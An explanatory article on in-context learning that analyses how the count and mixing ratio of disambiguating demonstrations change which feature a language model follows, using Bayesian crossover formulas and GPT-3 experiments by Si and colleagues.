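# How the number and mix of examples in a prompt change which feature a language model uses

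## Demonstrations, competing features and the model's default

A language model can adapt to a task from its prompt alone, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This is called in-context learning. The user writes some worked examples, called demonstrations or shots, each with an input and the desired output, and then adds a new input for the model to complete. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out the method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted in a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Today few-shot prompting usually means roughly 1 to 32 demonstrations, and many-shot prompting means dozens to thousands.

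A short list of demonstrations often fits more than one rule. The model's answers then depend on which rule it favours by default, and a user who meant the other rule needs to add examples that fit only that rule. Experiments are needed to determine how many such examples it takes and whether their number or their share of the prompt matters more. Most of the controlled tests used small, open or old models.

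### One prompt, two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with customer reviews. In the prompt, every positive film review has the label 1 and every negative restaurant review has the label 0, but nothing explains what the labels mean.

A feature is a property of the input that could determine the label. Here, the label could depend on sentiment (positive or negative) or subject matter (film or restaurant). These two features give the same label for some reviews and different labels for others.

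| Review | Label if sentiment decides | Label if subject matter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, restaurant | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, restaurant | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, film | 0 | 1 |

Positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews are ambiguous examples, because sentiment and subject matter give them the same label. Adding fifty more of either would not show which feature determines the label. A positive restaurant review is a disambiguating example, because the two features give it different labels and its actual label supports one of them. It can also test which feature a model uses when the prompt contains only ambiguous examples. The model has used sentiment if it answers 1 and subject matter if it answers 0.

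This ambiguity also occurs outside classification. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses the English-to-French translation pairs "menu: menu", which fits both translating and copying, and "soldier: soldat", which fits only translating. Whether an example is ambiguous depends on which rules are being compared. If the film reviews were also shorter than the restaurant reviews, length would be a third candidate, and a positive restaurant review would not help confirm or rule it out unless its length also broke the pattern.

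A task can be ambiguous even when its inputs are clear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an ambiguous task from an ambiguous input such as "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", where the task is clear (find whose phone it is) but the sentence lacks the answer. With an ambiguous task, a restaurant review can be clearly positive while the prompt leaves open whether sentiment matters.

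A model's default feature is the one it follows when the demonstrations fit two or more features equally well. Si and colleagues instead use the phrase for the label that a dataset originally carried, whether or not the model follows it. Defaults differ between models. On the film and restaurant prompt, one version of GPT-3 followed sentiment on 92.4% of the test reviews and another on only 56.1%.

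A model's defaults can also depend on prompt details that look neutral. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that the models they studied already tended to associate the label "0" with negative sentiment. A prompt that pairs 0 with negative reviews may therefore bias a model towards using sentiment before the reviews have any effect. To address this, Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned symbols to classes for each prompt. Tamkin and colleagues likewise randomised which class got the letter X and which got Y.

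### Measuring which feature a model follows

Feature accuracy is the share of test items on which the model answers as a given feature would, counting only items where the features disagree. For a feature *h*, Si and colleagues define it as

$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

where *D*<sub>test</sub> is the set of test items, *f(x)* is the model's label for item *x*, and *h(x)* is the label that the feature would give. The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they do not.

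Suppose the test has 50 positive restaurant reviews and 50 negative film reviews. A model labels 45 of the restaurant reviews 1 and 40 of the film reviews 0. It has followed sentiment 85 times, so its accuracy is 85% on sentiment and 15% on subject matter. The two figures add up to 100% as long as the model uses only the two permitted labels, because any answer that doesn't match one feature matches the other. In the actual test, Si and colleagues used 16 demonstrations, eight per label, and 1,200 test items, and averaged the results over three random draws of the demonstrations.

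Scores near 0% or 100% are easy to read. A score of 50% is not, because at least three kinds of behaviour produce it.

- **No preference.** The model registers both sentiment and subject matter, and neither wins consistently.
- **Answers unrelated to the review.** A model that tosses a coin scores about 50%. So does a model that answers 1 every time: it matches sentiment on all the positive restaurant reviews and on none of the negative film reviews. When Tamkin and colleagues gave two demonstrations and withheld the name of the relevant feature, people and many models landed near 50% by choosing between X and Y at random.
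- **Opposite preferences that cancel out.** A model might follow sentiment throughout under one set of demonstrations and subject matter throughout under another. The average is 50%, although the model was never indifferent.

When researchers pool results, opposite preferences can cancel out. In Si and colleagues' study, the original GPT-3 model averaged 46.9% across all tasks on the features that competed with the datasets' own labels, which looks like almost no preference. But that average includes 10.7% on sentiment analysis and 68.1% on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

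A few checks separate these cases. Scoring the restaurant reviews and the film reviews separately shows whether the model always gives the same label. Reporting results separately for each set of demonstrations shows whether the effects of different prompts cancel out. Adding new ambiguous reviews to the test distinguishes a model that uses both features from one that guesses at random. The features agree on these reviews, so a model that uses both will label nearly all of them correctly, while one that guesses will get about half wrong.

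### The total, the number that disambiguate, and their share

"More examples" can mean more demonstrations in total, more disambiguating demonstrations, or a higher mixing ratio, which is the share of demonstrations in a prompt that are disambiguating. Because the ratio depends on the other two quantities, an experimenter who changes one of the three must also change at least one other, and can hold at most one fixed.

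Suppose the user wants subject matter to decide, and writes three prompts.

| Demonstrations | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film, label 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative restaurant, label 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Positive restaurant, label 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Negative film, label 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **Disambiguating** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Mixing ratio** | 50% | 25% | 50% |

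A and B have the same number of disambiguating examples, B and C have the same total, and A and C have the same mixing ratio. Subject matter fits every demonstration in all three, so a strictly logical reader would reach the same answer each time, but a language model that leans towards sentiment might not.

If only the number of demonstrations that contradict sentiment matters, A and B should shift the model equally, because each has two. If only the proportion that sentiment fits matters, A and C should behave alike, because sentiment fits half the demonstrations in both, compared with three quarters in B. If only the total number of demonstrations matters, B and C should give the same result. Each hypothesis predicts that a different pair will match, so an experiment that varies only one property of the prompt cannot decide among them.

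Much of the existing evidence does not separate the effect of the number of disambiguating demonstrations from the effect of their proportion. To steer a model towards a chosen feature, Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 ambiguous demonstrations with disambiguating ones. This raised the number of disambiguating demonstrations from zero to eight and their proportion from zero to 50%, so either increase could explain any change in the model's answers.

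*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) made a similar comparison with two models, of 30 and 235 billion parameters. The experimenters drew 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations either from a pool that fitted several rules or from a pool that pointed more strongly to one. For the same number of demonstrations, the more informative pool gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally widened as the number rose. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the total number of demonstrations. It remains unclear whether the number of informative examples or their share causes the difference, because the two again changed together.

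The same care applies to the crossover count, the number of demonstrations at which a model becomes as likely to follow the new rule as its default. This count depends on the model's prior, which is how much weight it gives a rule before it sees any demonstrations. Contrary examples have to outweigh that prior. If a model reached the crossover at Prompt B, one researcher could report a count of eight and another a count of two, and both would be right by their own definitions.

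### Choosing a feature and reversing a label

A second family of experiments also sets demonstrations against a model's default, but uses reversed labels, which are demonstrations whose label words are swapped or permuted against their ordinary meaning. For example, the demonstrations might all be film reviews, with admiring reviews labeled "negative" and critical ones labeled "positive". Because every input is a film review, subject matter no longer plays any part. Sentiment still determines the label, but the model has to learn that the two label words have been swapped.

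In the film and restaurant prompt, the obstacle is the model's preference for one property of the review over another, while with reversed labels it is the meaning that the label words acquired in training. A model could readily overcome one of these obstacles but not the other.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) compared demonstrations labelled with ordinary labels, reversed labels, and unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". In the reversal experiment, they used 16 demonstrations per class and raised the proportion with reversed labels from 0 to 100%. They scored answers against the original labels, so accuracy below 50% on a two-label task meant that the model had followed the reversal.

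The percentages in this design are not equivalent to mixing ratios. When half of the labels are swapped at random, no rule connecting sentiment to the labels fits the demonstrations. At a mixing ratio of 50%, as in Prompt C, subject matter still predicts the label in every demonstration.

Scores near 50% are as hard to interpret here as they are for feature choice. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight reversed demonstrations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the ordinary label on 47.4% of film-review sentences, down from 90.4% with no demonstrations. The reversed examples clearly disrupted the model's usual behaviour, but that score does not show that the model learned the swapped rule.

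Pan and colleagues distinguish between two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the general look of the inputs and labels, and task learning is picking up a new pairing of inputs with labels. In their tests on GPT-3 and other models from 2023 or earlier, models given demonstrations with random labels still answered better than chance, but neither larger models nor more demonstrations improved the results much. When arbitrary symbols replaced the label words, large models improved with more demonstrations. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) traced the two abilities to largely different attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They studied open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

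Feature choice and label reversal both require the model to use the pairing of inputs with labels, so this distinction does not separate them neatly. But both ways of sorting reviews in the film and restaurant prompt are familiar, while reversed labels contradict ordinary usage. A model's failure to reverse its labels is therefore weak evidence that it would also fail to switch features.

The two tasks overlap in one case, when a prompt has a mixing ratio of 100% and every positive restaurant review is labelled 0 and every negative film review is labelled 1. Subject matter explains these labels, but so does sentiment with its labels reversed. Feature accuracy cannot separate the two explanations, because they predict the same label for every review where sentiment and subject matter disagree. Ambiguous examples can therefore be useful, since a positive film review would be labelled 1 under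 subject matter and 0 under reversed sentiment. More generally, Tamkin and colleagues say that additional examples gradually identify the right feature provided that the features are sufficiently decorrelated, meaning that neither one predicts the other.

### Why a wrong rule can go unnoticed

A user who submits only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews will see perfect results whether the model follows sentiment or topic. If the model follows the feature the user didn't intend, the error will appear with the first negative film review or positive restaurant review.

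The same thing happens when models learn through training instead of a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the underlying condition as two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

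*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case produced with demonstrations alone. The prompt gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression contained exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. The ten dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question first". The prompt contained no dialogue without unknowns, which would have distinguished between the two rules.

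## What Bayesian theory predicts about the number and mix of examples

When a prompt fits two rules, the model's prior determines which one it uses, as when Gopher output "What's 6?". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how many disambiguating examples would overturn that prior, and whether the ambiguous examples around them matter. Several research groups have modelled in-context learning this way. They agree on the basic calculation but not on how quickly the evidence builds up, which determines whether a long enough prompt can overcome any prior.

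### Prior plus evidence

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. Each document follows some pattern, such as a topic, a format or a way of pairing questions with answers, and the model predicts better once it has identified that pattern. Under the Bayesian account, the model handles a list of demonstrations in the same way. It already has many rules, and the demonstrations are evidence about which one applies. Pan and colleagues trace this idea to a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues.

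With only two rules in play, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

$$\frac{p(\text{new} \mid x)}{p(\text{default} \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{default})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{default})}$$

The left side is the odds of the new rule against the default after the model has seen the demonstrations *x*. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before any demonstrations. The last fraction, called the Bayes factor, measures how much better the new rule predicts the labels than the default does.

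Suppose a model given the film and restaurant reviews favours sentiment over subject matter by 55 to 1. A positive film review labelled 1 doesn't change those odds, because both rules predict the label equally well and the Bayes factor is 1. A positive restaurant review labelled 0 favours subject matter. If neither rule allowed exceptions, one such review would rule out sentiment, but real labels contain mistakes. If each rule gives the right label about 73% of the time, the review divides the odds for sentiment by 0.73/0.27, or roughly 2.7. Four such reviews divide them by about 55, which makes the two rules equally likely.

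Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{log odds} = \text{prior} + \text{evidence}$$

Odds of 55 to 1 against the new rule correspond to prior log-odds of about −4, using natural logarithms. Each disambiguating review adds 1 to this total and each ambiguous review adds 0. The crossover occurs when the total reaches 0.

### A formula for the crossover count

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns this sum into a formula that can be fitted to real models. Most of the tests used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The demonstrations gave the answers of a particular persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 demonstrations, and every label supported the new rule. The models were open and fairly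 small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, except for one with 70 billion.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a rule loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each label it gets wrong. When all *N* demonstrations support the new rule, the new rule gets none wrong and the default gets *N* wrong, so the evidence should grow in proportion to *N*. Earlier studies of long prompts had found slower growth. To match it, Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount, *N*<sup>−α</sup>, which gives

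$$\text{log odds} = b + \gamma N \cdot N^{-\alpha} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant *b* is the prior log odds, and it is negative when the model leans towards the default. γ is the strength of the evidence. α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how steeply the discount grows, with 0 meaning no discount. The probability of following the new rule is then a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of the log odds:

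$$p(\text{new} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, enters the formula only as a shift in *b*.

The discount comes from a pattern in measured losses. A model's loss is its penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next. In long prompts, the loss on the *n*th demonstration falls towards a floor as a power law, exceeding it by *A*/*n*<sup>α</sup>. Over *N* demonstrations, this excess adds up to roughly *AN*<sup>1−α</sup>/(1 − α), while an ideal learner under the mistake-counting assumption would accumulate evidence in proportion to *N*. The ratio of the two is γ*N*<sup>−α</sup>, with γ = *A*/(1 − α).

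This derivation describes the slowdown but does not explain it. A Bayesian reasoner who treated the demonstrations as independent would not discount them at all. One possible reason for a discount is that neighbouring examples in real documents tend to resemble one another, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent ones. Bigelow and colleagues do not test this explanation. The discount is large for late examples. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05.

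The crossover count follows from setting the log odds to zero:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this gives 4² = 16 demonstrations. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any model.

| Demonstrations, all supporting the new rule | Evidence | Log odds | Probability of following the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
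| 4 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 98% |

The model would barely move from its default after four demonstrations, but would follow the new rule 88% of the time after 36. A researcher who stopped at four might wrongly conclude that examples could not change the default.

The crossover count is also very sensitive to the constants. Doubling the prior to −8 raises the count from 16 to 64. Increasing α from 0.5 to 0.75 while keeping the prior at −4 raises it to 256. Small errors in fitting a curve to short prompts can therefore cause large errors in predicting where the crossover occurs in long prompts.

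The fitted curves tracked the measured ones closely, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted them to averages. For each number of demonstrations, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 randomly drawn prompts. On a single prompt, the probabilities may change much more sharply than the curve suggests, or change earlier or later.

### Adding ambiguous examples

Bigelow and colleagues did not test prompts that mix ambiguous and disambiguating demonstrations. The extension to mixed prompts that follows is an original derivation from a formula in their appendix, not one of their results, and their experiments do not test it. The appendix formula is

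$$\text{evidence} = \gamma N^{-\alpha}\,(m_{\text{default}} - m_{\text{new}})$$

where *m*<sub>default</sub> and *m*<sub>new</sub> are the numbers of labels that the default and the new rule get wrong. If a share *r* of the demonstrations disambiguates in favour of the new rule and the rest are ambiguous, the default gets *rN* labels wrong and the new rule gets none wrong. The evidence and the crossover count become

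$$\text{evidence} = \gamma r N^{1-\alpha} \qquad\qquad N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma r}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the same constants as before, the crossover takes 16 demonstrations when all of them disambiguate. At a mixing ratio of one half it takes 64, of which 32 disambiguate. At one quarter it takes 256, of which 64 disambiguate. Lowering the ratio raises the number of disambiguating demonstrations needed as well as the total.

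This result depends on the discount growing with the total number of examples in the prompt. Every demonstration in the original tests was informative, so the data could not show whether the discount depends on all examples or only on informative ones. If only disambiguating examples count towards the discount, the evidence is γ(*rN*)<sup>1−α</sup>, and the crossover takes 16 disambiguating examples at any ratio, compared with four for an ideal learner with no discount.

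| Mixing ratio | Discount grows with all demonstrations | Discount grows with disambiguating ones only | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| 50% | 32 of 64 | 16 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| 25% | 64 of 256 | 16 of 64 | 4 of 16 |

*Disambiguating demonstrations out of the total at the crossover, with b = −4 and γ = 1, and α = 0.5 where there is a discount.*

An experimenter could separate these cases by adding ambiguous examples to a prompt. Sixteen disambiguating examples alone bring the model to 50%. If the discount grows with the total number of demonstrations, adding 48 ambiguous examples lowers this to 12%, even though nothing in the prompt contradicts the new rule. In the other two cases, adding them has no effect.

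Writing *k* for the number of disambiguating examples makes the roles of number and share easier to see. When the discount grows with all demonstrations,

$$\text{evidence} = \gamma\, k^{1-\alpha}\, r^{\alpha}$$

At α = 0, only the number of disambiguating examples matters, and as α approaches 1, only their share does. At α = 0.5 they matter equally, so doubling either one while holding the other fixed multiplies the evidence by about 1.4. At this α, prompts A, B and C from the earlier comparison would supply evidence of 1, 0.71 and 1.41, so all three would affect the model differently.

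Besides diluting the other examples, ambiguous examples may also favor one rule, because they are neutral only if both rules predict their labels with equal confidence. Suppose sentiment gives the observed label of an ambiguous review a probability of 95% and subject matter gives it 90%. Each such review then lowers the log odds of subject matter over sentiment by about 0.05, and without a discount fifty of them would lower it by 2.7. A low mixing ratio would then hurt even an ideal learner.

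Contradicting examples have a much stronger effect than ambiguous ones because they subtract evidence. Suppose a prompt has 64 demonstrations, the constants are the same, and the discount grows with the total number of demonstrations. If all 64 support the new rule, the model follows it 98% of the time. If 16 of them are ambiguous, this falls only to 88%. If those 16 instead have labels that fit the default and contradict the new rule, the net count is 48 − 16 = 32, the evidence is 32/8 = 4, and the model follows the new rule 50% of the time.

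The same subtraction applies when some labels are reversed and others are ordinary. If 75% of the labels are reversed, the net evidence for the reversal is the same as at a mixing ratio of 50%. If half are reversed, the evidence cancels out and the model stays at its prior, however long the prompt is. This assumes that the ordinary and reversed rules are the only hypotheses. If random labeling were a third, it would become more probable as a half-reversed prompt got longer.

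### Crossing or ceiling

Under the log-odds model, a long enough prompt overcomes any finite prior at any fixed mixing ratio above zero, because the term *N*<sup>1−α</sup> grows without limit, though ever more slowly. The crossover may take too many demonstrations to be useful. For example, with a prior of −10, a mixing ratio of one quarter and the illustrative constants, it occurs at 1,600 demonstrations.

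Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, also predict a crossing, but without the discount. In their law the log odds of the new rule grow in a straight line with the number of demonstrations *n*:

$$\text{log odds} = \log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

The two ρ terms are the prior probabilities of the new rule and the default. *P*<sup>+</sup> and *P*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities that the new rule and the default give to a correct example of the new rule. *K* is a fitted measure of how efficiently the model learns from each example. In small models trained on artificial data, *K* tended to rise with the length of the examples, which suggests that one informative example can have as much effect as several less informative ones.

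This law predicts a plateau that is easy to mistake for a failure to switch to the new rule. As the prompt grows, the probability the model assigns to the new rule approaches 1, but its probability of giving the right answer levels off at *P*<sup>+</sup>. If *P*<sup>+</sup> is 0.6, the measured curve flattens at 60% even though the default no longer has any influence. This would happen if a model learned that subject matter decides the label but could not reliably tell film reviews from restaurant reviews. Bigelow and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the probability of a rule-consistent answer equals the probability of the rule.

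The fits do not show which form of growth is right. On the small models, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 5% of a learning curve and predicted the rest. Their Bayesian law had an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, four competing laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. They also found that many models got worse near the end of their context windows, and they excluded the last tenth of the window from the analysis. None of these laws predicts such a decline, which could make long prompts less effective whichever feature the examples favour.

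A different kind of discount, in which each new example multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a constant factor below 1, puts a ceiling on the examples' total weight. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models sequences of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which weighs every flip equally, roughly matched the shape of the models' predictions but fitted them poorly. Adding the discount improved the fit. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

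Gupta and colleagues did not apply this to competing features, but it implies a limit on the total weight of the examples. If each example keeps a fraction δ of its weight whenever another arrives, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − δ), however long the prompt is. This limit is about 11 fresh examples' worth at the highest δ they measured and about 1.4 at the lowest. Overcoming a prior of −4 when each fresh example is worth 1 would require a δ above 0.75. Only three of the eight models exceed that, so no number of demonstrations would be enough for the other five.

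The mixing ratio would then determine whether a crossover happens. With δ = 0.9 and the disambiguating examples spread evenly, the evidence levels off near 10 when every example disambiguates, near 5 when half do and near 2.5 when a quarter do. It would therefore outweigh a prior of −4 in the first two prompts but never in the third. Moving the disambiguating examples to the end would also make a crossover more likely, whereas their position makes no difference in the log-odds model. However, Gupta's figures may overstate how much a model forgets when all the demonstrations follow one rule, because in Gupta's task the coin changes halfway through, so ignoring old flips improves predictions.

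### Rules the model does not already have

All these calculations assume that the new rule has a nonzero prior probability. If that probability is zero, *b* is minus infinity and no amount of evidence produces a crossover. A model can therefore learn a rule from a prompt only if its training gave that rule a nonzero prior probability.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that they trained from scratch. In one task the model saw balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next ball. Two strategies explained most of its behaviour. A memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of those from training and works out which. A generalising predictor allows for any mixture of balls and estimates it from the draws. The model's preference for memorising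 followed a formula that Bigelow and colleagues later adapted for prompts:

$$\text{log odds of memorising} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C$$

In this formula, *N* counts training steps, not demonstrations. Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data, and *C* is a penalty for that predictor's greater complexity. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the model generalises. Later, the accumulated difference in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the model moves towards memorising. With three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training.

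The formula offers one explanation for a default, which is that a network starts with a preference for simple strategies that training data can override. It also has the same structure as the formula for mixed prompts, with Δ*L* replacing the mixing ratio. As the two strategies' predictions become more alike, Δ*L* approaches zero and the crossover time approaches infinity, as the crossover count does when almost every demonstration is ambiguous. This similarity lends some support to a discount based on total length, but the formula describes training, and in-context learning may not work the same way.

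When a prompt contains a long series of draws from an unfamiliar urn, the generalising predictor converges on the true mixture, while the memorising predictor settles on the closest urn from its training, so its accuracy stops improving. A model that blends the two would end up somewhere in between. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so applying it to unfamiliar tasks is an extrapolation.

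The task-recognition account implies a stricter limit. In its pure form, the pairing of inputs with labels has no effect, but that pairing is the evidence a disambiguating example provides. In the log-odds model, γ would therefore be zero, and the language model would stay at its default however many such examples the prompt contained.

Pan and colleagues found that recognition explains much, but not all, of in-context learning. Across 16 classification datasets, even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. But when the labels were arbitrary symbols, the largest GPT-3 model and the open 66-billion-parameter model OPT could match their accuracy with ordinary labels after 16 demonstrations, so they must have used the pairing of inputs with labels. The gains were smaller for natural language inference than for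 sentiment. Smaller models barely improved with more demonstrations, which in Bayesian terms means their γ was close to zero.

Pan and colleagues accept that even this learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model matches the pairings to a concept from pretraining. This is compatible with the Bayesian account, which would then predict that enough examples can switch a model to a rule it already has, but that they improve its performance only up to a limit if it lacks the rule. Dozens of examples should therefore be able to switch a capable model from sentiment to subject matter, since both are familiar. Swapped label words may have no counterpart in pretraining, which would fit the plateaus that some studies report under reversed labels.

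### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) object to the whole Bayesian approach in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a consistency requirement called the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a coin, gives a probability of heads for the next flip, and then generates 50 more flips itself. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the probability of heads, averaged over many such runs, should stay the same. If it drifts, the model is treating its own output as evidence, and its predictions do not come from consistent Bayesian updating.

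The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written as patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

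One result from Falck and colleagues nevertheless agrees with the log-odds model. They measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt included more coin flips, and compared this with Bayesian learners that give every flip a constant reduced weight. A constant reduction raises the uncertainty but does not change the rate at which it falls. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty fell at a slower rate, which suggests that the models discount flips more as the prompt gets longer.

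The martingale property is closely related to the role of order. If a Bayesian reasoner believes that the order of the examples carries no information, shuffling them does not change its predictions. The log-odds model also ignores order, since it contains only counts. Language models are sensitive to order, however, so two prompts with the same number and mix of examples can produce different answers, and a crossover count can only be an average over orderings.

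Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction but not a close approximation. They measured how many more bits a model needs than an exact Bayesian predictor to encode the next symbol in a random sequence. (A fair coin flip takes one bit.) After 256 symbols, the excess for sequences with two distinct symbols was 0.020 bits on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits on a 14-billion-parameter one. With four distinct symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw symbol frequencies, especially after few symbols.

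This is good evidence that the models' predictions respond sensibly to simple evidence on average. It is weaker evidence about defaults, because the Bayesian predictor in these comparisons started with almost no preference between the symbols. Chlon and colleagues did not test whether a model's strong preference weakens at the right rate.

A more recent test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), found that models generally update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. It showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of coins that came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often predicted nearly all heads or nearly all tails when the flips supported a moderate estimate. A single discount therefore cannot describe every model, and a crossover count measured on a small model may be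 too high for a large one.

Samanta and colleagues also tested separately what models infer and how they use it. They showed the models 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then asked for the user's type and for a prediction of the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but were not reliably better at predicting the rating. A model might likewise infer that subject matter determines the labels and still answer according to sentiment. This would count as a failure to switch when measured by feature accuracy, and someone using the log-odds model would wrongly attribute it to weak evidence or a strong prior.

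The theory is least reliable for short, ambiguous prompts. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained small transformers on sequences from about 12,000 artificial sources, for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction at every step. The models' predictions matched it for the first few symbols, diverged while many sources still fitted the sequence, and came closer again as the sequence became less ambiguous. Larger models did better later in the sequence, but the early gap remained at every size. Training on more short sequences did not significantly reduce that gap.

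## Experiments in which two features fit the examples equally well

The Bayesian account is least reliable for short, ambiguous prompts, and much of the direct evidence about which feature a model uses by default comes from such prompts. Si and colleagues, who devised the film and restaurant prompt, ran the founding study in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, the original base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Both are far less capable than current models. The team first measured which of two features each model followed, then tried to change the model's choice with disambiguating examples, instructions, meaningful label words and explanations.

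### The defaults of two GPT-3 models

Si and colleagues used four classification tasks. In each, they paired the dataset's existing label (the standard label) with several competing features, one at a time.

| Task and dataset | Standard label | Rival features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis (IMDb and Yelp reviews) | Positive or negative | Subject matter, length, final punctuation, capitals, the word "food" or "nice" | 89.3% | 97.3% |
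| Toxicity (CivilComments) | Toxic or not | Gender, sexuality, religion or race of the people mentioned, length, capitals | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Natural language inference (MultiNLI) | Implied or not | Genre, word overlap, length, negation | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Question answering (BoolQ) | Yes or no | Question word, word overlap, question structure, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |

*The last two columns give the share of test items on which each model followed the standard label, averaged over the rivals.*

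Each prompt contained 16 ambiguous demonstrations in random order, with no instructions. The experimenters adjusted the models' outputs to offset any general tendency towards one label. They left out smaller versions of GPT-3 because these often did no better than chance on tasks like natural language inference.

With reviews, both models followed sentiment against almost every rival. The one exception was davinci's near-even split between sentiment and subject matter.

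On the two tasks with pairs of texts, text-davinci-002 followed the standard label against every rival feature, while davinci usually followed the rival. Davinci's tendency, which Si and colleagues describe as a preference for shallow features, varied from feature to feature. In natural language inference, it followed genre (government documents against fiction or telephone transcripts) on 88.5% of items and word overlap on 69.5%. It followed length about half the time (52.3%) and negation a little less than half (41.9%).

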